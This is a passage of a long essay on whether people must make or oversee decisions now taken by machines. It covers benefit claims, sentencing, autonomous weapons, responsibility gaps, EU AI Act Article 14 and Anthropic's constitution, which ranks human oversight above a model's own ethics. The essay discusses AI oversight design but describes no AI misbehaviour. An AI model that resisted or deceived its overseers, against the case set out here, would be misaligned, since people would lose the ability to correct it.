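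A better machine that applied the statute step by step might remove this difficulty by giving her the right kind of reason. But Tasioulas thinks it still couldn't be answerable, because it can't commit itself to upholding the law or take responsibility for what it does to her. Its designers and managers are responsible, but only indirectly, and each bears only a small share of the responsibility.

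The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know the judge might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers the algorithm. Tasioulas sides partly with the offenders. When we punish people, we treat them as responsible for what they did, which is a kind of respect we don't extend to small children or animals. He suggests that the fullest form of this respect requires a sentencer who can also take responsibility.

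This is persuasive for punishment, because blame is something people address to each other. Refusing someone a benefit isn't blaming them, but if the letter implies that the woman could work if she tried, she may want to hear that from a person who believes it. She could ask why the physiotherapist's notes counted for so little, and the official would have to defend that judgment or withdraw it. A manager could explain why the office bought the system, but he couldn't defend the judgment about her, because he didn't make it.

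Tasioulas also values what he calls solidarity, the relation between an official and a citizen who each use their reason to work out what the same law requires. He thinks this relation is valuable largely regardless of whether the decision is correct, although grossly unjust laws can destroy it.

Some will object that he is comparing real machines with ideal officials. He replies that it makes sense to hope for these qualities from a human decision-maker but not from an AI system. That is a reason to keep trying to get better officials, but it does little for a claimant whose official spends six minutes on each file. The argument from answerability also holds only as long as machines can't take responsibility. Greater accuracy wouldn't give them that ability, but a very different kind of machine might have it.

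### Role-reversibility

A different answer is that a human decision-maker could have been in the claimant's place. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to their effects. A judge, for example, knows that they could one day be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this role-reversibility, and think it makes judgment a form of self-rule, because citizens judge one another instead of submitting to something above them.

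Criminal juries are their central example. Twelve people decide whether someone goes to prison, then return to ordinary life under the same criminal law. The argument is that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants, because a machine can't go to prison and has no life for prison to interrupt.

The argument from role-reversibility doesn't depend on how accurate machines are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson looked for such an argument because they expect the claim that people catch machines' mistakes to "wear thin as technology evolves". If the point is that citizens should govern one another as equals, the benefit belongs to everyone, and a single defendant who prefers a machine can't give it up on everyone's behalf. Role-reversibility therefore supports excluding machines from a decision more than it supports letting individuals opt out.

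The argument fits the benefits office less well than the jury. The official who decides the woman's claim could hurt her own back and send in the same form. But an official with a secure salary and generous sick pay is much less likely to need the benefit than a warehouse worker is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for a "meaningful sense" in which the roles could change places, and it's unclear whether a remote possibility is enough. If it isn't, many human decisions also fail the test, such as a rich judge's decision to sentence someone for stealing food.

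### Empathy and mercy

Ponce Solé's case for the reserve of humanity relies heavily on empathy. He argues that discretion involves emotion and will as well as thought, and cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who held that people need feelings to decide well. Officials also have to infer explanations from incomplete facts, which philosophers call abduction, and Ponce Solé thinks this requires seeing a situation from someone else's point of view. An official who reads that the woman walks to the shops may guess that she goes on good days and regrets it the next day, while software that has never felt pain might record only that she can walk.

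In this version, empathy is valuable because it leads to better decisions. If a machine learned to make the same guess, the argument would no longer apply, and Ponce Solé ties his conclusion to the current state of technology. He also gives reasons that rely less on empathy, such as the right to a hearing and to a decision whose grounds one can understand.

Tasioulas offers a version that doesn't depend on better results. He argues that when a judge reduces a sentence because the offender had an abusive childhood, she also expresses fellow feeling, the thought that she might have done the same in his place. The same sentence from a machine would not have that meaning. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this to their own view, claiming that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy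 can't be automated even in principle.

The offender may care more about the two years he won't have to serve than about what those years express. That meaning may still matter, but his priorities suggest limits on how much accuracy or leniency one should give up for it.

### Huq's case against the right

Huq examines these and other justifications and concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He focuses on government decisions about individuals, such as bail and welfare. People already choose a system's goal, data and tests, so he thinks the right has a distinct meaning only if it requires a person to make a judgment after the machine has classified someone.

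He argues that accuracy can't justify it, because machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do, and human review can introduce new ones. He compares this to US federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, which in effect added human discretion to a simple algorithm. The gaps between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

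Huq also doubts that people feel more respected by a human. Someone who appears before an official may have her failings discussed by a powerful stranger who dislikes her. He thinks the remaining wish for human contact may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that the next generation may not share it. This is a good reply to arguments based on how claimants feel, but it doesn't address Tasioulas's point about answerability, since a cold and unpleasant official could still have to defend her reasons.

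Huq takes the hardest case for his argument from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, who was then refused housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that this is troubling, but he says that if everyone refused can appeal, so can the "Elizabeth Taylors", people whom the system was right to refuse but who can persuade an official otherwise. Officials can't reliably tell the two groups apart. Education and money may have more influence on who appeals than merit does, and a benefit that goes to an Elizabeth may leave less for someone needier. If the system ignores facts that matter, he would rather fix it for everyone than correct decisions one at a time. Where the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, new facts will seldom change the outcome.

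Huq's most important contribution is to compare the one rescued claimant with the total number of errors, because sympathy for Catherine makes it easy to forget the other claimants. However, an office can both repair its system and hear appeals. Appeals may be how it learns that the physiotherapist's notes are in a database the system can't read, and Huq grants that they might help diagnose errors. His point about fixed lists also doesn't apply to a standard like "reasonably expect". His argument about money is stronger, because an official who hears appeals has less time for tests that might help thousands of people.

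Others say that the state owes people reasons. Huq answers that governments often give none, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied earlier. The designers did supply reasons for the rule, but the woman may still want to know why it applies to her, though many officials who apply rules would have little to add.

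A weaker claim is that people have a right to be treated as individuals, and not to suffer for what similar people did. Huq replies that good human judgment also generalises, and that a machine can take individual evidence into account. He makes a partial exception for findings about the past, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is away, can reasonably bet that it is blue now, but only a friend who looks at it has a belief that depends on the screen's actual colour. Holding someone responsible on statistics alone is like making the owner's bet. Huq thinks this could matter for deterrence, and perhaps for blame, but that most government systems make predictions rather than findings about the past.

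Some arguments concern society as a whole. Human decisions may slow down a state that would otherwise use its powers too freely, and may leave the law more room to develop. Huq accepts some of this but thinks scattered individuals with a right to complain are a poor check on powerful institutions.

He warns that giving officials more room for compassion also gives them more room for prejudice. He cites Britain's National Health Service and the US Great Society programmes as achievements that contradict the idea that good government needs immediate human contact. These are awkward examples, since a health service provides a great deal of human contact, but he probably means that patients were entitled to treatment without having to win a clerk's sympathy.

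Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future, and elsewhere he would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He lists welfare among the areas that suit machines, so on his view a machine could decide the woman's claim. But if "reasonably expect" calls for a moral judgment, he would have to leave the claim with the official, because machines are bad at such judgments and not because she has a right to a human decision.

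### Whether role-reversibility escapes Huq's objections

None of these replies quite answers the role-reversibility argument, which is about how citizens stand towards one another. The argument doesn't depend on human decisions being more accurate or more pleasant to receive, or on machines being unable to have reasons. Huq comes closest to addressing it in a footnote on the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who links the law's moral claim on people's allegiance with their participation as equal citizens. Huq says he is not sure he has a complete response and doesn't find the general idea compelling, but he gives those who do no reason to reject it.

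He objects more directly to the argument from mercy. Mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and he concludes that the hope for it can't support a right. But a prisoner with no right to parole can still have a right to a hearing before a board that can grant it. Similarly, a defendant with no right to mercy could still be entitled to a judge capable of it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a more serious challenge in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends. Human judges may need it, but AI judges might achieve the same ends without it. If its purpose is to stop judges from becoming a privileged class that punishes others for things it will never be punished for, AI judges may not need it because they have no class to protect. However, the people who own or configure them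 might, and they could be much harder to put on trial than a judge.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that role-reversibility is valuable in itself, because judging one another as equals is part of self-rule. The disagreement is then about whether a society loses something when its members no longer judge one another, even if machines judge them fairly. For readers who think it does, role-reversibility remains a reason to have people make these decisions, despite Huq's article.

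This reason for having people decide can be outweighed. If human juries convicted twice as many innocent people as a machine would, those people would suffer for the sake of everyone else's self-rule, and most of them would surely prefer the machine. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say their reason applies even if machines become better "in every utilitarian sense", but that doesn't mean it always prevails. They need to say how many extra mistakes equality justifies. The answer is probably some for a criminal trial and very few for a benefit claim, where an error can leave someone unable to pay rent and the official was never much like a juror.

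### Protecting human agency by other means

The labour lawyer Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the right doesn't work, but draws a different lesson. He considers the motives behind Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He argues that putting a person in the loop of each decision can no longer secure human agency by itself, and that the law should find ways to involve people before, after and above the loop.

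At the benefits office, involvement before the loop might mean that disabled people help decide how the system should treat conditions that come and go, before anyone builds it. After the loop, claimants or their unions could challenge its decisions, individually or in groups. Above the loop, a public body could inspect the system and suspend it. A hundred people with bad backs could probably change more in these ways than one woman could by asking for an official.

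This would give people more influence over the system, and may well prevent more harm than Article 22 does. But it replaces one kind of agency with another. The woman might have helped design the system that refuses her, yet nobody would have judged her case. If she only wanted a correct and fair result, she has no complaint. Someone who believes in answerability would say she is still owed a person who can tell her why she was refused. The two proposals are compatible, since a right to contest a decision before an official is one way of involving people after the loop.

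### When a decision is partly a machine's

All of this assumes people can tell a human decision from a machine's. The ICML paper warns that the distinction is not always clear, and that hybrids of people and AI will blur it further. An official might read a language model's summary of the woman's file, ask the model which rules apply, and send a letter it drafted. The official might even have learned the job from such drafts, and the model might have learned from thousands of decisions by the official's predecessors.

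*SCHUFA* addresses part of this problem with a test of how strongly the person relied on the machine. But that test suits a single score better than a long exchange in which the official asked twenty questions and rejected four of the answers. Counting the words or minutes that the official and the machine each contributed would not help much either, since an official can spend an hour polishing the wording of a refusal without considering whether to refuse.

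It may help to ask what the human decision is for. If it is for answerability, the official must be able to give reasons she accepts as her own and change the result when those reasons fail. She can do this with a letter she didn't write, as ministers do with speeches. If it is for role-reversibility, the judgment must come from someone who could be on the receiving end. An official who defers to the model on the one question that matters, whether the claimant could be expected to work, doesn't meet this requirement even if she wrote every word of the letter herself. If it is for empathy, someone must have thought about what the claimant's weeks are like. A reviewer can't tell from the log files whether anyone did, and might have to ask the official what she remembers about the case.

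## The view that a human must control and answer for what machines do

Suppose the benefits office does automate disability claims, and the system wrongly refuses the former warehouse worker. She falls behind on her rent and loses her flat before anyone corrects the mistake. When she asks who is to blame, the answer may be nobody, because the software company had tested the system thoroughly, the office had used it as instructed, and no one could have predicted that her particular mix of clinic letters would cause the error.

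Some people believe that a person must stay in control of what machines do so that someone can always answer for it. They have developed this view most fully for weapons, which do the worst harm and may leave an operator only seconds to step in.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines had upset the traditional way of assigning responsibility. If a lathe injures someone, the maker is responsible for a bad design and the operator for misusing it. This is fair because both could have known what the lathe would do. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, so Matthias thought that neither could fairly be blamed. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

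The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. Blaming the designers seems unfair if they warned the air force that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't pick the target, and blaming her seems less fair the more the aircraft decides for itself. Blaming the aircraft is pointless because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

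People can know how often a machine makes a mistake without being able to predict each one. A company may not know which emails its spam filter will wrongly block next week, but still know that it wrongly blocks about one in a thousand. Similarly, a commander may know that her autonomous aircraft sometimes attacks surrendering soldiers. If she launches it where soldiers are likely to surrender, she is reckless, so there is no responsibility gap. A gap arises only if the harm happens even though everyone took reasonable care.

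Most people accept that nobody is to blame when a bridge collapses because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. Sparrow would reply that the bombing is no accident, because something chose the target. But if the aircraft's choice is just a complicated mechanical event, it seems no different from the bridge's collapse, and if it is a choice in the full sense, the aircraft might bear some responsibility itself. Sparrow thinks such weapons could fall in between, like child soldiers, who are neither fully under their commanders' control nor fully responsible for what they do. It is hard to say whether any machine is in that position.

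The woman may also face a more ordinary problem. Perhaps somebody was careless after all, such as the contractor who never linked the physiotherapist's database, and she can't find out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people and machines now share tasks and affect one another's work, and that the more complex the whole is, the harder it becomes to work out who is responsible. Better records would help with that, but not in a case where nobody was at fault.

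### Paying and answering

One legal objection is that the law can make someone liable even if nobody was at fault. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, however careful she was. A state already has to answer for violations by its armed forces even if nobody can identify the soldier. On this view, a legislature could close the gap in responsibility by making the makers or users of learning machines liable regardless of fault.

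*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses moral responsibility and liability as separate problems. The usual reply to the lawyers relies on the same distinction. Being liable means having to pay, whereas answering for a choice means giving one's reasons for it and accepting blame if they are bad. An insurer could compensate the woman for her flat without anyone explaining why she lost it.

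How much this leaves out depends on what people want from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are four gaps. One concerns culpability, or who deserves blame. Two concern accountability, since people may be unable to explain what they did with a system's help, either to those affected or to the public. The last concerns active responsibility, because people who build and use a system may not feel obliged to prevent the harm it could do.

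Liability serves the last of these fairly well, because a company that has to pay for every wrongful refusal has a strong motive to prevent them. The woman might care more about that, and about the money, than about anyone's remorse. Liability provides much less accountability. One could reasonably settle for compensation and a better system after losing a flat, but that is harder when a state has killed someone's son.

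Better machines would close some of these gaps but might leave others open. If the benefits system never made a mistake, there would be no wrongful refusals to blame anyone for, so the culpability gap would close. But people it correctly refused might still want someone to explain the decision, and voters might still want a minister to defend the policy. If a weapon attacked only lawful targets, its attacks would not be war crimes, but someone who shares Sparrow's view of war would still want a person to be responsible for the deaths.

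### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, published a paper in 2013 on the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what that meant, since the government could say the same of any weapon that a person switches on. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

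The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments that disagreed about the details could all support it. The United States preferred its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from a 2012 Pentagon directive that allows autonomous weapons if they pass a review. In a 2015 primer, the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define the campaigners' phrase. They suggested that whoever uses a weapon should make an informed, conscious decision, know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained with a properly tested weapon.

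Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the concept is meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. The best-known account, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A shoplifter who would have left the shop on seeing a police officer was responding to reasons, whereas one whose compulsion would have made him steal anyway was not. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set two similar conditions for a system and the people around it.

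**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. To test this, one asks what those people are trying to achieve and avoid, which facts matter to those aims, and whether the system would behave differently if those facts were different. The benefits office wants to pay people who can't reasonably be expected to work, so it matters whether the woman has bad weeks. The system fails the test if it would refuse her claim either way.

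**Tracing.** What the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and its likely effects, and to see that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Neither condition says that anyone has to press a button.

### Eight seconds to approve a target

In a hypothetical case, armed drones guard a road near a front line. Their software finds vehicles, classifies them and outlines suspected rocket launchers in red. An operator in a container forty kilometres away has eight seconds to approve or reject each attack. No drone fires without her approval, so there is a person in the loop.

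The operator's commanders want to destroy rocket launchers and spare civilians. The software recognises launchers by shape and heat, and a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes is much the same in both. The software therefore gives the same output whether the tubes are pipes or rockets, which is the fact that matters most. The operator can't correct for this, because the picture is too grainy for her to tell the difference and eight seconds is too short to ask anyone. She approves the attack, as she would have if the lorry had been a launcher. The drones and the operator together therefore fail the tracking condition, although she did her job attentively.

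They may fail the tracing condition as well. The operator had two days of training, mostly on the controls, and doesn't know that the software confuses pipes with rockets. An engineer at the manufacturer does know, but assumes the operators check for it. The commander believes "94%" on the screen means that 94 of every 100 such targets are launchers, but it is only the software's internal score. Each has part of the knowledge and thinks someone else is responsible.

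In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing its two crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had very little time, so they fired.

A weapon can be under better human control than the drones even if nobody approves each shot. Many warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because no sailor could react fast enough. Suppose a captain turns one on in empty waters, knowing what it will shoot at and that no airliner passes within range. The gun responds to the facts that matter to her, and she understands both the gun and her responsibility for using it. The same gun would fail this test if she left it on near a busy airport. The drones might also pass if the army used them only on a road it knew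 to be free of civilians, or if the operator had a clear picture and ten minutes to decide.

The conditions have awkward consequences. If a commander wants to kill civilians and her weapon reliably does so, she has a good deal of control over it. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven can reply that wanting to kill civilians isn't a moral reason, but then their condition measures how well she behaves as well as how well she controls the weapon. It may be simpler to treat having control and using it well as separate things.

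Better machines would also affect the two conditions differently. Software that could tell pipes from rockets would come closer to satisfying the tracking condition without the operator's help. But improving the software's judgment would not help the commander understand it, and a more capable system may well be harder to understand. If machines stopped making mistakes, therefore, only the tracing condition would still require a person.

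### The moral crumple zone

After the attack on the farm lorry, investigators would find the operator's approval in the log, and she would probably take much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly take the moral and legal blame for a failure, but that this protects the technology instead of a person.

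Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators relied on this misleading light and made things worse, yet many early accounts blamed them.

Blame is harder to assign in a later case. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and no one else at the company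 faced a criminal charge. The driver was at fault, but Uber had asked her to monitor a car that nearly always drove itself, which people do badly.

A moral crumple zone can be worse than a responsibility gap, because somebody takes blame that belongs to others instead of nobody taking it. Organisations have some motive to create jobs like this, since an official who signs three hundred automated refusals a day costs little and can be blamed when one of them goes wrong. Requiring a human in the loop without saying what she must know, or how much time she must have, could make this more common. The tracing condition gives some protection because it requires the person named as responsible to understand the system. In the drone case, it places responsibility on the engineer and the commander, who could have found out about the pipes, before the operator, who could not.

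### Three purposes of oversight

Laws and company policies often call for human oversight without stating its purpose. Oversight has at least three purposes, and an arrangement that serves one may be useless for another.

One purpose of human control is to catch errors. That job should go to whoever or whatever does it best, which may be a specialist who checks a sample of cases, or even a second machine. If people add more errors than they remove, this purpose gives no reason to involve them.

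Another purpose of human control is to assign responsibility. For this, it matters that someone understood the system and could have acted differently, but she needn't check every case. The captain of the warship can answer for the gun without approving any of its shots. The drone operator can answer for very little, even though he approves every shot he fires.

Oversight can also keep people in charge of their own affairs. Suppose a town council uses software to plan its bus routes, and the software proposes dropping the cemetery stop because hardly anyone uses it. The software is right about the passengers, but the councillors keep the stop because they think a town should have a bus to its cemetery. Oversight lets them decide what the buses are for. That power would be worth having however good the software became, though councillors could also use it for worse reasons, such as keeping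 a stop because one of them lives next to it.

### The EU's Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act counts systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so it covers the woman's claim. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the drones. According to the article, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its main requirements serve different purposes:

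| What overseers must be able to do | Purposes it mainly serves | Value if the system never erred |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | Catching errors | None |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | Catching errors | None |
| Interpret the output correctly | Catching errors, placing responsibility | Helps an official explain the decision |
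| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Catching errors, keeping people in charge | Lets people choose differently |
| Stop the system | Catching errors, keeping people in charge | Lets people withdraw the task |

The article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule seems meant only to catch errors, since a second reviewer does not strengthen responsibility for the decision and may make it less clear who is responsible.

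Article 14 is therefore mostly about the failings of machines, and a government that believed it had a flawless system could argue that much of the article had lost its purpose. The reference to fundamental rights could support a different reading, though the article doesn't state it. If being judged by a person is part of human dignity, even a perfect system might put a fundamental right at risk.

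It also leaves largely unclear who answers for a decision. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which should make crumple zones rarer. Neither provision settles whether the official or her office should take the blame when she overlooks a mistake.

### The oversight priority in Anthropic's constitution

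The American AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models to accept human oversight. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for them, a document it uses in training to describe how they should think and behave. If aims conflict, Claude should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight first and ethics second during the present phase of AI development. Under the constitution, Claude may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist oversight.

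Anthropic puts human oversight ahead of a model's own ethics because, it says, training is imperfect and may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that the model may not detect. If the model put its own ethics first, it would act on those flaws, and people would have no chance to correct them. Anthropic's reference to the present phase of development suggests that this priority is a response to present failings.

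Anthropic doesn't want Claude's support for human oversight to depend on how sure Claude is of its own judgment, since a model with flawed values might be just as sure as one with good values. Ulysses' crew had similar instructions. The reason for tying him up applied only near the Sirens, but they were to ignore his opinion on whether to untie him. The reason for Claude's rule is also conditional, but people outside the model, with better evidence about its values, would have to decide when to relax the rule.

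Anthropic expects to let its models do more on their own as trust in them grows. It treats giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody could take back as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. One can read this caution as another way to catch errors, because nobody could repair a mistake of that kind. It also fits the aim of keeping people in charge, which matters more when a whole society is deciding whether to hand power to machines.

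### The weapons talks

No treaty yet requires meaningful human control of weapons. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and says they are already in use and spreading. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread.

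In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes two bans they wanted in a treaty, one on weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and one on weapons that target people. An ICRC expert objected that such weapons turn a human life into something for sensors and algorithms to process.

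The two bans rest on different kinds of reasons. The first would no longer apply to a weapon that became predictable, but the second forbids letting machines target people at all, so even a weapon that never hit a civilian would break it. The second ban is also harder to defend against a government that says precise autonomous weapons would spare civilians, as the United States has argued in earlier talks. If that were true, some civilians would die because of the ban, and its defenders would have to argue that keeping machines from targeting people justifies those deaths.

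The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At its seventh review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

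Løvold (2026), who edits a newsletter for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

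The conference ended on 21 November by giving a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because more than ten years of talks had produced even less, and the same states can block the result in 2028.

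### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US government were fighting over contract terms while diplomats argued over a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion for the early history of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

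Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

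Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each of its two restrictions. It said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, an objection that better AI would remove. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and more accurate surveillance would violate those rights further. On weapons, the company was therefore asking for less than the campaigners in Geneva, who want to keep machines from targeting people no matter how reliable the machines become.

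The appeals court had a different worry about reliability. Its majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A soldier whose software stops working because of a supplier's rule has also lost control of the system.

Both sides could say they wanted a human in control, but they disagreed about which human. One argument for the department is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and nobody voted for Anthropic. But "any lawful use" limits a weapon only as much as the law does. No treaty bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's own directive permits them after review, so Anthropic's contract contained a limit that the law did not. That limit was weak because the department could buy from a company that didn't ask for it.

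## The view that the better decision-maker should decide

If a computer system decided disability claims better than officials do, keeping those claims with officials would harm people, just as a ban on precise autonomous weapons might. Some people think this should settle the question. In their view, the former warehouse worker needs the benefits office to make a correct decision that treats her like others in her position and arrives before her rent is due, and whoever or whatever can best provide that should decide.

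People who hold this view can agree that having a person judge claims has some value. They object that the claimants bear the losses. If a philosopher persuades parliament to reserve these decisions for officials, the philosopher loses nothing, but claimants whom officials wrongly refuse lose months of income for the sake of a value they may not share.

### Five hundred extra errors

Some invented numbers help to show what the price might be. Suppose 10,000 people claim disability benefit in a year. Officials working alone get 12% of the claims wrong, the system alone gets 7% wrong, and officials who review the system's recommendations get 9% wrong. That makes 1,200, 700 and 900 errors. Compared with full automation, having officials decide costs 500 extra errors and having them review costs 200. (Review can do worse than the system alone if, for example, officials correct 150 of its mistakes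 and introduce 350 of their own.)

Accuracy-dependent reasons can't justify either figure, because the figures already include every mistake that officials catch. The justification has to come from something like answerability or role-reversibility. To judge whether these are worth the extra errors, one can imagine a claimant choosing before she knows how her claim will turn out. Having an official decide would raise her risk of a wrong decision from 7% to 12%. If we assume for simplicity that every error is a wrongful refusal that costs the claimant €6,000, then having an official decide costs each claimant €300 on average, and a review costs €120.

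Some people would give up €300 to have a person judge them, but someone who has just applied for a disability benefit probably wouldn't. The €300 is also an average of unequal losses, since most claimants lose nothing and a few lose €6,000.

The 200 errors are easier to justify, but only if the review gives claimants something they value. An official who forms her own view of the case and can defend it gives the woman most of what Tasioulas thinks she is owed. If the official approves the output without examining the case, the woman gets almost none of that, and even 200 errors are too many. A right to opt out deals with the complaint more directly, because each claimant who wants an official accepts the extra risk for herself.

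### Who bears the errors, and who can appeal

The totals don't show who the mistakes happen to. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants have conditions that come and go, as the woman's does, and the system handles these badly. Again the numbers are invented:

| Errors among | Officials decide all claims | System decides all claims | Officials decide only fluctuating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claimants with fluctuating conditions | 120 | 300 | 120 |
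| 9,000 other claimants | 1,080 | 400 | 400 |
| All claimants | 1,200 | 700 | 520 |

Full automation still prevents 500 errors overall, but it raises the woman's risk from 12% to 30%. She could fairly complain that the office is improving its average by putting her at greater risk. Someone who cares only about outcomes can agree, and would send her claim to an official because officials decide such claims better. This is a reason for a human decision, but it depends on officials being more accurate.

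Easy appeals reduce the harm from the extra errors human officials make. If four in five wrongly refused claimants appealed and won within a month, the 500 extra errors would leave only 100 people with a lasting loss. But easy appeals also weaken the case for having officials decide first, since a claimant who wants a person to judge her could appeal to an official if the system refused her. This arrangement works less well for people who are too ill or discouraged to appeal.

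### The right to a better decision

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese draws a general principle from Huq's critique of the right to a human decision. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he argues that if machines do better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse decision by a person. "Better" covers due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy, and the government has to test and audit its systems to show they meet this standard. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision.

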